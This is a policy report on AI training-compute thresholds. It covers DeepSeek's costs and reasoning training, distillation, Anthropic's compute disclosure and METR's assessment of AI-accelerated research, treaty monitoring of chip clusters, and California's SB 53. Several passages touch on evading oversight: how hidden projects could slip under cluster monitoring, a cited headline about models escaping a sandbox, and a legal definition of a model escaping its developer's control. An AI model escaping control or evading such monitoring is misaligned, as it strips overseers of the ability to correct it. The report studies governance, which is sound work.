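DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This figure covers only the final training run, and the technical report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs. Newspapers still compared it with the billions that American companies were spending.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes the comparison with V3 less dramatic. He also cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. V3's training run used 2,048 chips. If the reports were right, DeepSeek was a large laboratory with an efficient model, and its experience is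 weak evidence of what a small group could do with $6 million.

### How R1 learned to reason

R1 owes its abilities to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. DeepSeek first tried this on V3's pretrained version without showing it any worked solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning. A program then checks the final result against the known solution, or runs the code the model has written. The program never judges the reasoning itself. Each answer gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

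A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right answer scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the correctness reward teaches the model nothing, so the method needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

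During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, although the training did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent as the model rechecked its work more often. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To produce R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, more reinforcement learning and a round of ordinary fine-tuning.

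| Test | GPT-4o | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 759 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |

This extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, 5% of the total for V3, and cost about $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. It doubled the score on the mathematics test. The gain on repairing real software was much smaller, because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

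V3 and R1 have the same compute total if only pretraining is counted. Heim and Koessler had preferred this measure partly because later training usually added only around 1%. The European rules count all training compute, which raises R1's total by about 5% but leaves it far below the threshold of 10^25. Because V3's parameters were public, other companies could also add their own reinforcement learning without paying for the pretraining.

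### More thinking from the same model

OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months before R1, when it released an early version of o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published with the release, showed that accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computing at the time of use. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that to 83%, and using a second trained system to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

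A version of o1 with extra training in programming also attempted the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions per problem that the contest allows, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions, the same model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

R1 needs far less compute to answer a question than it took to train. It uses roughly 2 × 37 billion FLOP for each token it writes, so an answer of 32,768 tokens, the longest DeepSeek allowed in its tests, takes about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP. A thousand such answers take 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used for V3's pretraining. Anyone running the model can use that much, long after the developer has reported its training compute. The developer can at least test the model before release with plenty of tokens for reasoning, but a training-compute threshold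 alone doesn't require such tests.

### Distillation

A model can also benefit from computing that someone else paid for if its developer trains it on a stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation, and much of it is ordinary practice. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that companies distil their own large models into smaller ones and that OpenAI sells tools for doing so.

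DeepSeek used R1 this way. It collected about 800,000 sample answers, most of them reasoning from an R1 training checkpoint, and fine-tuned six smaller models on them. All six became better at reasoning. The samples total 4.3 billion tokens, and three passes over them take only about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP even for the largest of the six, which has 70 billion parameters. That is about 1/600 of the compute used to pretrain V3.

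Counting the compute used to produce synthetic data, as the European rules do, barely changes this. R1 used roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP to generate 4.3 billion tokens, or several times that including the answers DeepSeek discarded. Training R1 itself took more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, none of which is included in the student model's data-production count.

V3 may have learned from other companies' models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though they say DeepSeek did not add such text deliberately. Later cases look more organised. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that, according to a report by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

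How much this helped is unclear. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that distillation can speed up a laboratory that is behind, but judges the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described to be "very mixed". Laboratories also pick up ideas from each other without copying outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that once one company makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put more effort into reproducing it. Several laboratories followed o1 with reasoning models of their own.

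### A break, or a point on the curve?

The best evidence that V3 broke with the trend is a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model of the previous summer. Training Llama took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much as V3, yet V3 outperformed it five months later. At threefold progress a year, the compute needed for the same performance should have fallen by a factor of only 1.6 in that time. But the comparison overstates DeepSeek's progress, because Llama was a conventional model that didn't use a mixture of experts and was unusually inefficient for its date.

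Amodei argued the opposite, that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also worse than the American models of a year before, by perhaps a factor of two in compute. A model that cost an eighth as much would therefore have been normal, and V3 probably cost at least an eighth as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

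Amodei was writing to defend export controls on chips, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. Still, his reading of V3 fits the evidence better. The main techniques were already public, and the saving is within the range researchers have estimated for the field's annual efficiency gains.

R1 is harder to place on a curve. Amodei considered it less impressive as engineering because it repeated what OpenAI had done, but he described reasoning training as a new paradigm, still at such an early stage that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore make good reasoning models for a while, until the leaders scaled up reasoning training too. For a regulator in late 2024, this was a sudden gain because a small increase in training spending greatly improved some abilities.

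Even on the "expected point" reading, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year. Amodei also allows for breakthroughs, saying that the leading companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having 1.2 or 2 times as much compute, and occasionally one equivalent to having about ten times as much.

### How close the followers are

By December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured its lag by counting the days since a closed model with at least the same score on a combined index of tests first became publicly available. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the parameters on 4 November, and 93 days by 3 December. R1 was 130 days behind when it was released. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

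Other measures show larger gaps. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests. K3.1 Pro's relative performance also varies by test. According to IT之家's Chinese report on the release, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on one test of computer work but lost by 39.4% to 65.8% on a set of very hard academic questions.

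In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without "drafting", its word for following American companies. The term comes from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. Drafting includes distillation, copying methods that have already worked, buying older training data cheaply, and theft.

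The estimate builds on work by IFP, an American think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation halves that lead. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months, distillation has helped the Chinese laboratories about as much as four times the compute would have. The fourfold figure is very rough because IFP had little evidence for the size of this effect and relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with smaller models distilled from R1.

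A compute threshold that covers only the largest developers can also slow smaller ones, because they depend on what the largest release. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each new model back for six more months of safety testing, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap between them might hardly change. But once a follower has built a model with the same dangerous ability and published its parameters, nobody can withdraw them.

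Anthropic and OpenAI now also hide their models' full reasoning to make imitation harder. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90% to 99% cut in the data that distillers collect, though it expects them to find workarounds. ChinaTalk notes that programming ability is hard to protect because customers have to see the code and the actions a model takes, and a rival can test that code and train on whatever works.

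### Why large runs have not gone away

A shortage of chips seems to be hurting other Chinese developers, which suggests that V3 did not make large amounts of compute unnecessary. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. The US government had tightened the rules on renting them from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Together with the defences against distillation, this could widen the gap to an estimated nine months. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip is a weak substitute, with a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second against at least 3.5 × 10^16 for Nvidia's Rubin.

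The leading companies did make their training runs smaller for a time. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for GPT-4.5. The news site Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), gives two reasons. First, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. Second, reasoning training brought comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Both conditions were temporary, because companies were building much larger data centres and reasoning training was itself becoming expensive. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* forecasts that the compute used for reasoning training will grow very fast until it catches up with total training compute, and that its growth will then slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year.

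In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to reasoning and other training done after pretraining. He believes the company's pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. That improvement could come from better methods as well as from bigger training runs.

Open-weight models have grown much larger. Kimi K3, the model behind K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3. Moonshot claims that it is also about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), thinks the model's size explains many of its gains. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. At that size, pretraining reaches the European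 threshold after 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. It reaches the Californian threshold after 160 trillion. Moonshot then added large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, so K3.1 Pro is probably close to the European threshold or above it.

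## Claude in 2026: frontier models trained below 10^26 operations

DeepSeek and Moonshot were catching up with the leaders. Most models from Anthropic, one of those leaders, also stayed below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2026. The company disclosed this on 4 December 2026 in an article by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, whose advice on model size the Chinchilla team had corrected.

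### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. The article was mainly about how well Anthropic's models predict text, but IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* also reported the compute figure. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that these Claude models included some that "have pushed the frontier of capabilities". McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread. A count of pretraining alone could have left out a large part of the computation.

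Anthropic gave no total for any single model and did not explain how it counted. The method could change the answer considerably. If a developer trains a model partly on the outputs of a larger one, the total depends on whether it includes the larger model's training. The same problem arises when a developer continues pretraining an existing model and releases the result under a new version number. A plain count also treats eight-bit and sixteen-bit operations alike, although Nvidia's Rubin chips perform eight-bit operations 4.4 times as fast.

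The word "most" also allows for exceptions. The Claude models, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus, and then Fable and Mythos. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of AI training runs on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below that threshold.

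Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters for each token and trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the shortcut formula. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10^25. Nesov adjusted the new guess to fit the disclosure, so it is not independent evidence. The revision does show how far off a well-informed outsider could be about a model already on sale.

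Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an even higher estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's long-run trend pointed to about the same number. The disclosure doesn't rule out Greenblatt's estimate, since Mythos may be one of the exceptions, but it puts most of the Claude range at less than a tenth of the trend.

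Low training compute doesn't prove that a developer has made a breakthrough, since a company with many customers has good reason to sell small models that are cheap to run and to use its remaining chips for research. Whatever the reason, the disclosure weakens Pilz and colleagues' hopeful argument for watching the largest spenders. That argument assumed that leading developers would keep training above the threshold, but in 2026 one of them mostly trained below it.

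### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A month before the disclosure, METR had published better evidence that something other than training compute was driving Anthropic's progress. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work on the assessment at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

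METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw a great deal of internal data. The data included test scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute figures, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

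METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score fitted from many tests. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

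Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because the tests understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

Much of the evidence for a speed-up comes from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The three models make that harder to believe. An official who waits for a model's release therefore sees the field as it was several months earlier.

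METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to check whether the model succeeded. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. This limitation matters less for dangers such as breaking into computers, where the attacker either gets in or doesn't, than for those that involve long research projects with no clear measure of success.

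### Ruling out training compute

METR, which had Anthropic's compute figures, was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Companies have increased the size of their training runs for years, which accounts for part of the ordinary pace of progress. To explain a doubling of that pace, compute would have had to start growing faster around October 2025. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, called gains in compute efficiency "one very large component" of the acceleration.

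Doubling the pace of progress can require much more than doubling efficiency gains. Suppose that test scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that Anthropic's training compute used to grow fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grew 12-fold a year. Doubling the pace of score gains would require squaring that growth, to 144-fold a year. If training compute still grew only fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold.

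| Pace compared with before | Growth in effective compute per year | Efficiency growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.3 | 25-fold | 6-fold |
| 2 | 144-fold | 36-fold |
| 3 | 1,728-fold | 432-fold |

The starting figures are rough averages for the field, not Anthropic's own, and the highest result is hard to believe. But even in the row for 1.3, the yearly efficiency gain doubles. If a regulator had left a threefold margin for a year of progress, it would be gone in a little over seven months.

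### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called the figure substantially uncertain. It thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR found that the models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although researchers told it they saw "signs of life".

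Staff reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls, users of the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company as much. *My picture of the present in AI* explains why the effect shrinks. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to algorithmic progress, alongside compute for experiments, and algorithmic progress is perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress.

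Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this last point to question the 80%. In a model taken from Greenblatt,

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by both people and AI. If research compute stays fixed, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute doubles as well, twice the labour is enough. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The exact share depends on the exponents, which nobody has measured well, but the direction of the correction is convincing.

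The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more radical objection in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. At the time nobody attributed the speedup to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why this later speedup could not be the same gain from reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

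That explanation is compatible with METR's view of late 2025 and fits the public scores well. But METR had seen evidence that nostalgebraist hadn't seen, and judged that AI's contribution had since grown. The dispute matters a lot for forecasts, because gains from reasoning training would eventually run out, while gains from using AI in research might lead to further gains. It matters less for a compute threshold, which would miss much of the improvement in either case.

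Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In a separate review, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra notes that Anthropic's securities filing in early November said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

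### What the public could not see

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which an official would need to decide whether a compute threshold is still in the right place. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion.

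McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable concern about publication, but a much weaker reason for keeping the evidence from a government. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

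### Could AI find the breakthrough itself?

So far, AI has mostly helped people do research faster. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks its effect might soon be more abrupt. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the company had been testing its models on unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when a new model, which predicted text somewhat better than the previous ones, began producing groundbreaking results one after another.

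Pachocki argues that the same could happen in deep learning, where researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. An avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. For this, AI would only need to become very good at searching for better pretraining algorithms, not take over the whole research process.

The history of language models gives this some support. The Chinchilla split was a simple idea, and the field missed it for two years because of a badly chosen learning-rate schedule. Anyone with a few chips could have developed the components of the transformer. If many more such ideas remain undiscovered, a system that can read every paper and try every combination might find them quickly.

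Mathematics is a favourable comparison, however, because a mathematician or a computer can check a proof step by step, while testing a new training method requires training a model with it. Pachocki concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments, and attributes OpenAI's rapid pretraining gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Automation explains a smaller part, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

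An AI researcher limited to small experiments might also discard methods that, like the transformer, show their full value only at scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks such methods only slightly undermine forecasts of AI-driven progress, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months and scale changes little in that time.

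Tadepalli's formula implies that if AI increased research labour a hundredfold while research compute stayed the same, software progress would become about 13 times as fast. That is far faster than any current rule could keep up with. The formula assumes that more labour always helps, for instance by improving the choice of experiments. If every promising idea needed its own large run, extra labour would soon stop helping.

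OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some evidence of how close AI is to this. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its members.

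Under Tadepalli's formula, those answers imply that agents raise a team's output by only 17% or 32%, far from an avalanche and far below METR's estimate for Anthropic. But a survey about giving up today's tools is weak evidence about the effect of a model that suddenly becomes good at finding ideas, which is what Pachocki saw in mathematics. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident and its view had changed several times.

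### Treaties that monitor large clusters

Several proposals for an international agreement on AI depend on the kind of chip tracking and inspection that Shavit described. Owners would have to register every cluster above a certain size, inspectors would check how the clusters are used, and the agreement would limit or forbid the largest training runs. This works as long as projects too small to be noticed are also too small to build anything very dangerous.

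Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, would let AI development continue under supervision and require developers to share their algorithmic advances with the public. As backslashN describes the reasoning, this openness would be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use the advances. Supervised development would then have to stay ahead of development on unmonitored chips.

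The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

Falling compute needs put a time limit on any such regime. Let K be the compute that a dangerous ability takes today, U the compute that a hidden project could use, and g the factor by which efficiency grows each year. The hidden project can begin its run after

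t = ln(K/U) / ln(g)

years. At the speed in the European Commission's H100 example, 16 chips running for a year perform 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and 1,000 chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The table gives t in years:

| Compute the ability takes today | Efficiency growth per year | 16 hidden chips | 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 3-fold | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 10^27 | 10-fold | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 10^26 | 3-fold | 5.5 | 1.7 |
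| 10^26 | 10-fold | 2.6 | 0.8 |

If negotiators discover that the ability takes a tenth of the compute they had assumed, they lose about two years at threefold growth and one year at tenfold. Faster growth in efficiency cuts the remaining time by more than half. The commenter 2001zhaozhao, in backslashN's thread, thought that Anthropic's disclosure might point to both problems, so a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers had modelled. A sudden tenfold gain would be worse, because if the ability takes 10^26 FLOP, the project with 1,000 chips could start at once.

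Nesov was less pessimistic about monitoring large clusters, because whether it works depends on which models are dangerous. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods have since made pretraining about three times as efficient. A model equal to Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP, or about 26,000 H100s running for 90 days, and that many are hard to hide. If these guesses are right, monitoring would still have worked at the end of 2026, but with a much smaller margin than its supporters had expected.

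### Lower caps and limits on research

One response is to lower the limits. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP restrains only developers who obey the treaty, while a hidden project is limited by the size of the cluster it can keep secret. Lowering the limit on unregistered clusters from 1,000 chips to 16 would gain almost four years if efficiency grows threefold a year, and just under two if it grows tenfold. Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers, so the rule would reach universities, hospitals and many small companies, and would require far more inspection.

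Lower caps might set the leading countries back less than they fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that because each step in capability takes several times more compute, American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose relatively little capability. For the same reason, a hidden project would be less far behind than its small number of chips suggests.

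Governments could also try to slow the growth in efficiency. The mildest way is to keep new methods from being published. Anthropic did a version of this voluntarily when it cut material from METR's report, whereas Plan A would require developers to share their advances. Secrecy slows hidden projects, but it also makes it harder for other governments to know how much compute a dangerous model now needs. Confidential reports to inspectors would solve part of that problem if the inspectors could keep the methods from leaking.

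Restricting the research goes further, and Anthropic has tried a very mild form. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the wait, and that the company decides for itself what counts as exempt safety research. The 14-day wait probably has little effect on speed, since researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

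A treaty would need something much stronger than a waiting period, and compliance would be hard to verify. A large training run needs buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, but algorithmic research can consist of a few people with notebooks and some small experiments. Inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and informants to find it.

Experiments can at least be detected through their use of chips, which is why Tadepalli favours rules that restrict research compute. Inspectors already inside the big data centres could check how much compute goes to experiments as well as to final training runs. A limit on those experiments might slow an AI system that has more ideas than it can test. It would most affect methods whose benefits appear only in large runs, which large developers would find difficult to hide.

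It would do little about discoveries that don't take much compute. By Barnett's count, all the experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could repeat them in about an hour and a half.

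## California's 10^26 threshold and the proposals to change it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American state law written for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Anthropic's account of its training compute, most of the Claude models it released in the law's first year fell below that threshold.

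### Who has to do what

The law sorts developers by training compute and then by revenue. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

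| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date and intended uses | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
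| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months | No | Yes |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers that break the rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

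Each large developer writes its own framework, which the state can then enforce, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for models. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this as a way to collect evidence while nobody yet knows which rules would work. However, that evidence comes only from models above the compute threshold.

A start-up that uses investors' money to fund a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but has little revenue, gets only the lighter duties. The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's figures, so a fast-growing company can pass $500 million in March and remain in the lighter category until the following January.

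Whether the incident and transparency duties apply depends on the model as well as the company. If a large developer trains one model above 10^26 FLOP and five below it, it needs a transparency report only for the first. The law encourages developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models but does not require it. Anthropic, for example, may well be a large frontier developer because of Mythos or Fable and still have no duty to report an incident involving one of its smaller models.

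### What counts towards the total

California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". A company that pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. This is better than counting pretraining alone, because reasoning training can now take a large share of the compute. California also counts integer operations, so a developer can't keep arithmetic out of the total by doing it in whole numbers.

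The California text does not mention generating synthetic data, which the European rules include. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to have one model write training examples and another 6 × 10^25 to train a second model on them, the second model's total is only 6 × 10^25 on a plain reading of the text.

A start-up that fine-tunes another company's huge open-weight model, adding 1% to the training compute, does not become a frontier developer. The total includes the original run, but the definition of a frontier developer requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the start-up has used only the extra 1%.

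Developers calculate their own training compute and don't have to disclose it in the transparency report. If a model has no California report, an outsider cannot tell whether the model is below the threshold, the company used a favorable counting method, or the company broke the law. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that such rules need accounting standards that limit strategic gaming, give the same result at different companies and don't discourage safety work. A developer just below a threshold that counts every operation has a reason to skip extra safety training.

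### How the update power shrank

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, proposed a tougher bill called SB 1047. According to Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an early version covered any model trained with 10^26 FLOP and any model expected to have abilities similar to those of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The second test amounted to a threshold on effective compute, so it would have tightened as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model trained in 2026 would have met it with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A breakthrough that made algorithms ten times as efficient would have lowered the requirement tenfold again, without any official having to act.

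The clause was weak because someone would have had to decide what a 10^26 model of 2024 could do and whether a model that did not exist yet would match it. Legislators removed the clause and instead required that a model take more than 10^26 FLOP and that this compute cost more than $100 million. The cost condition made the threshold worse over time, because as computing gets cheaper, a run of the same size can fall below $100 million and leave the bill's scope.

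A later version of SB 1047 gave a nine-member state board the power to adjust the compute thresholds, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. It also set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning, above which a modified model counted as a new one. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In a veto message quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that by focusing only on the most expensive and largest models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security".

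Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), became the basis for SB 53, although it held that compute alone was not the best way to decide whom to regulate, according to the article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*.

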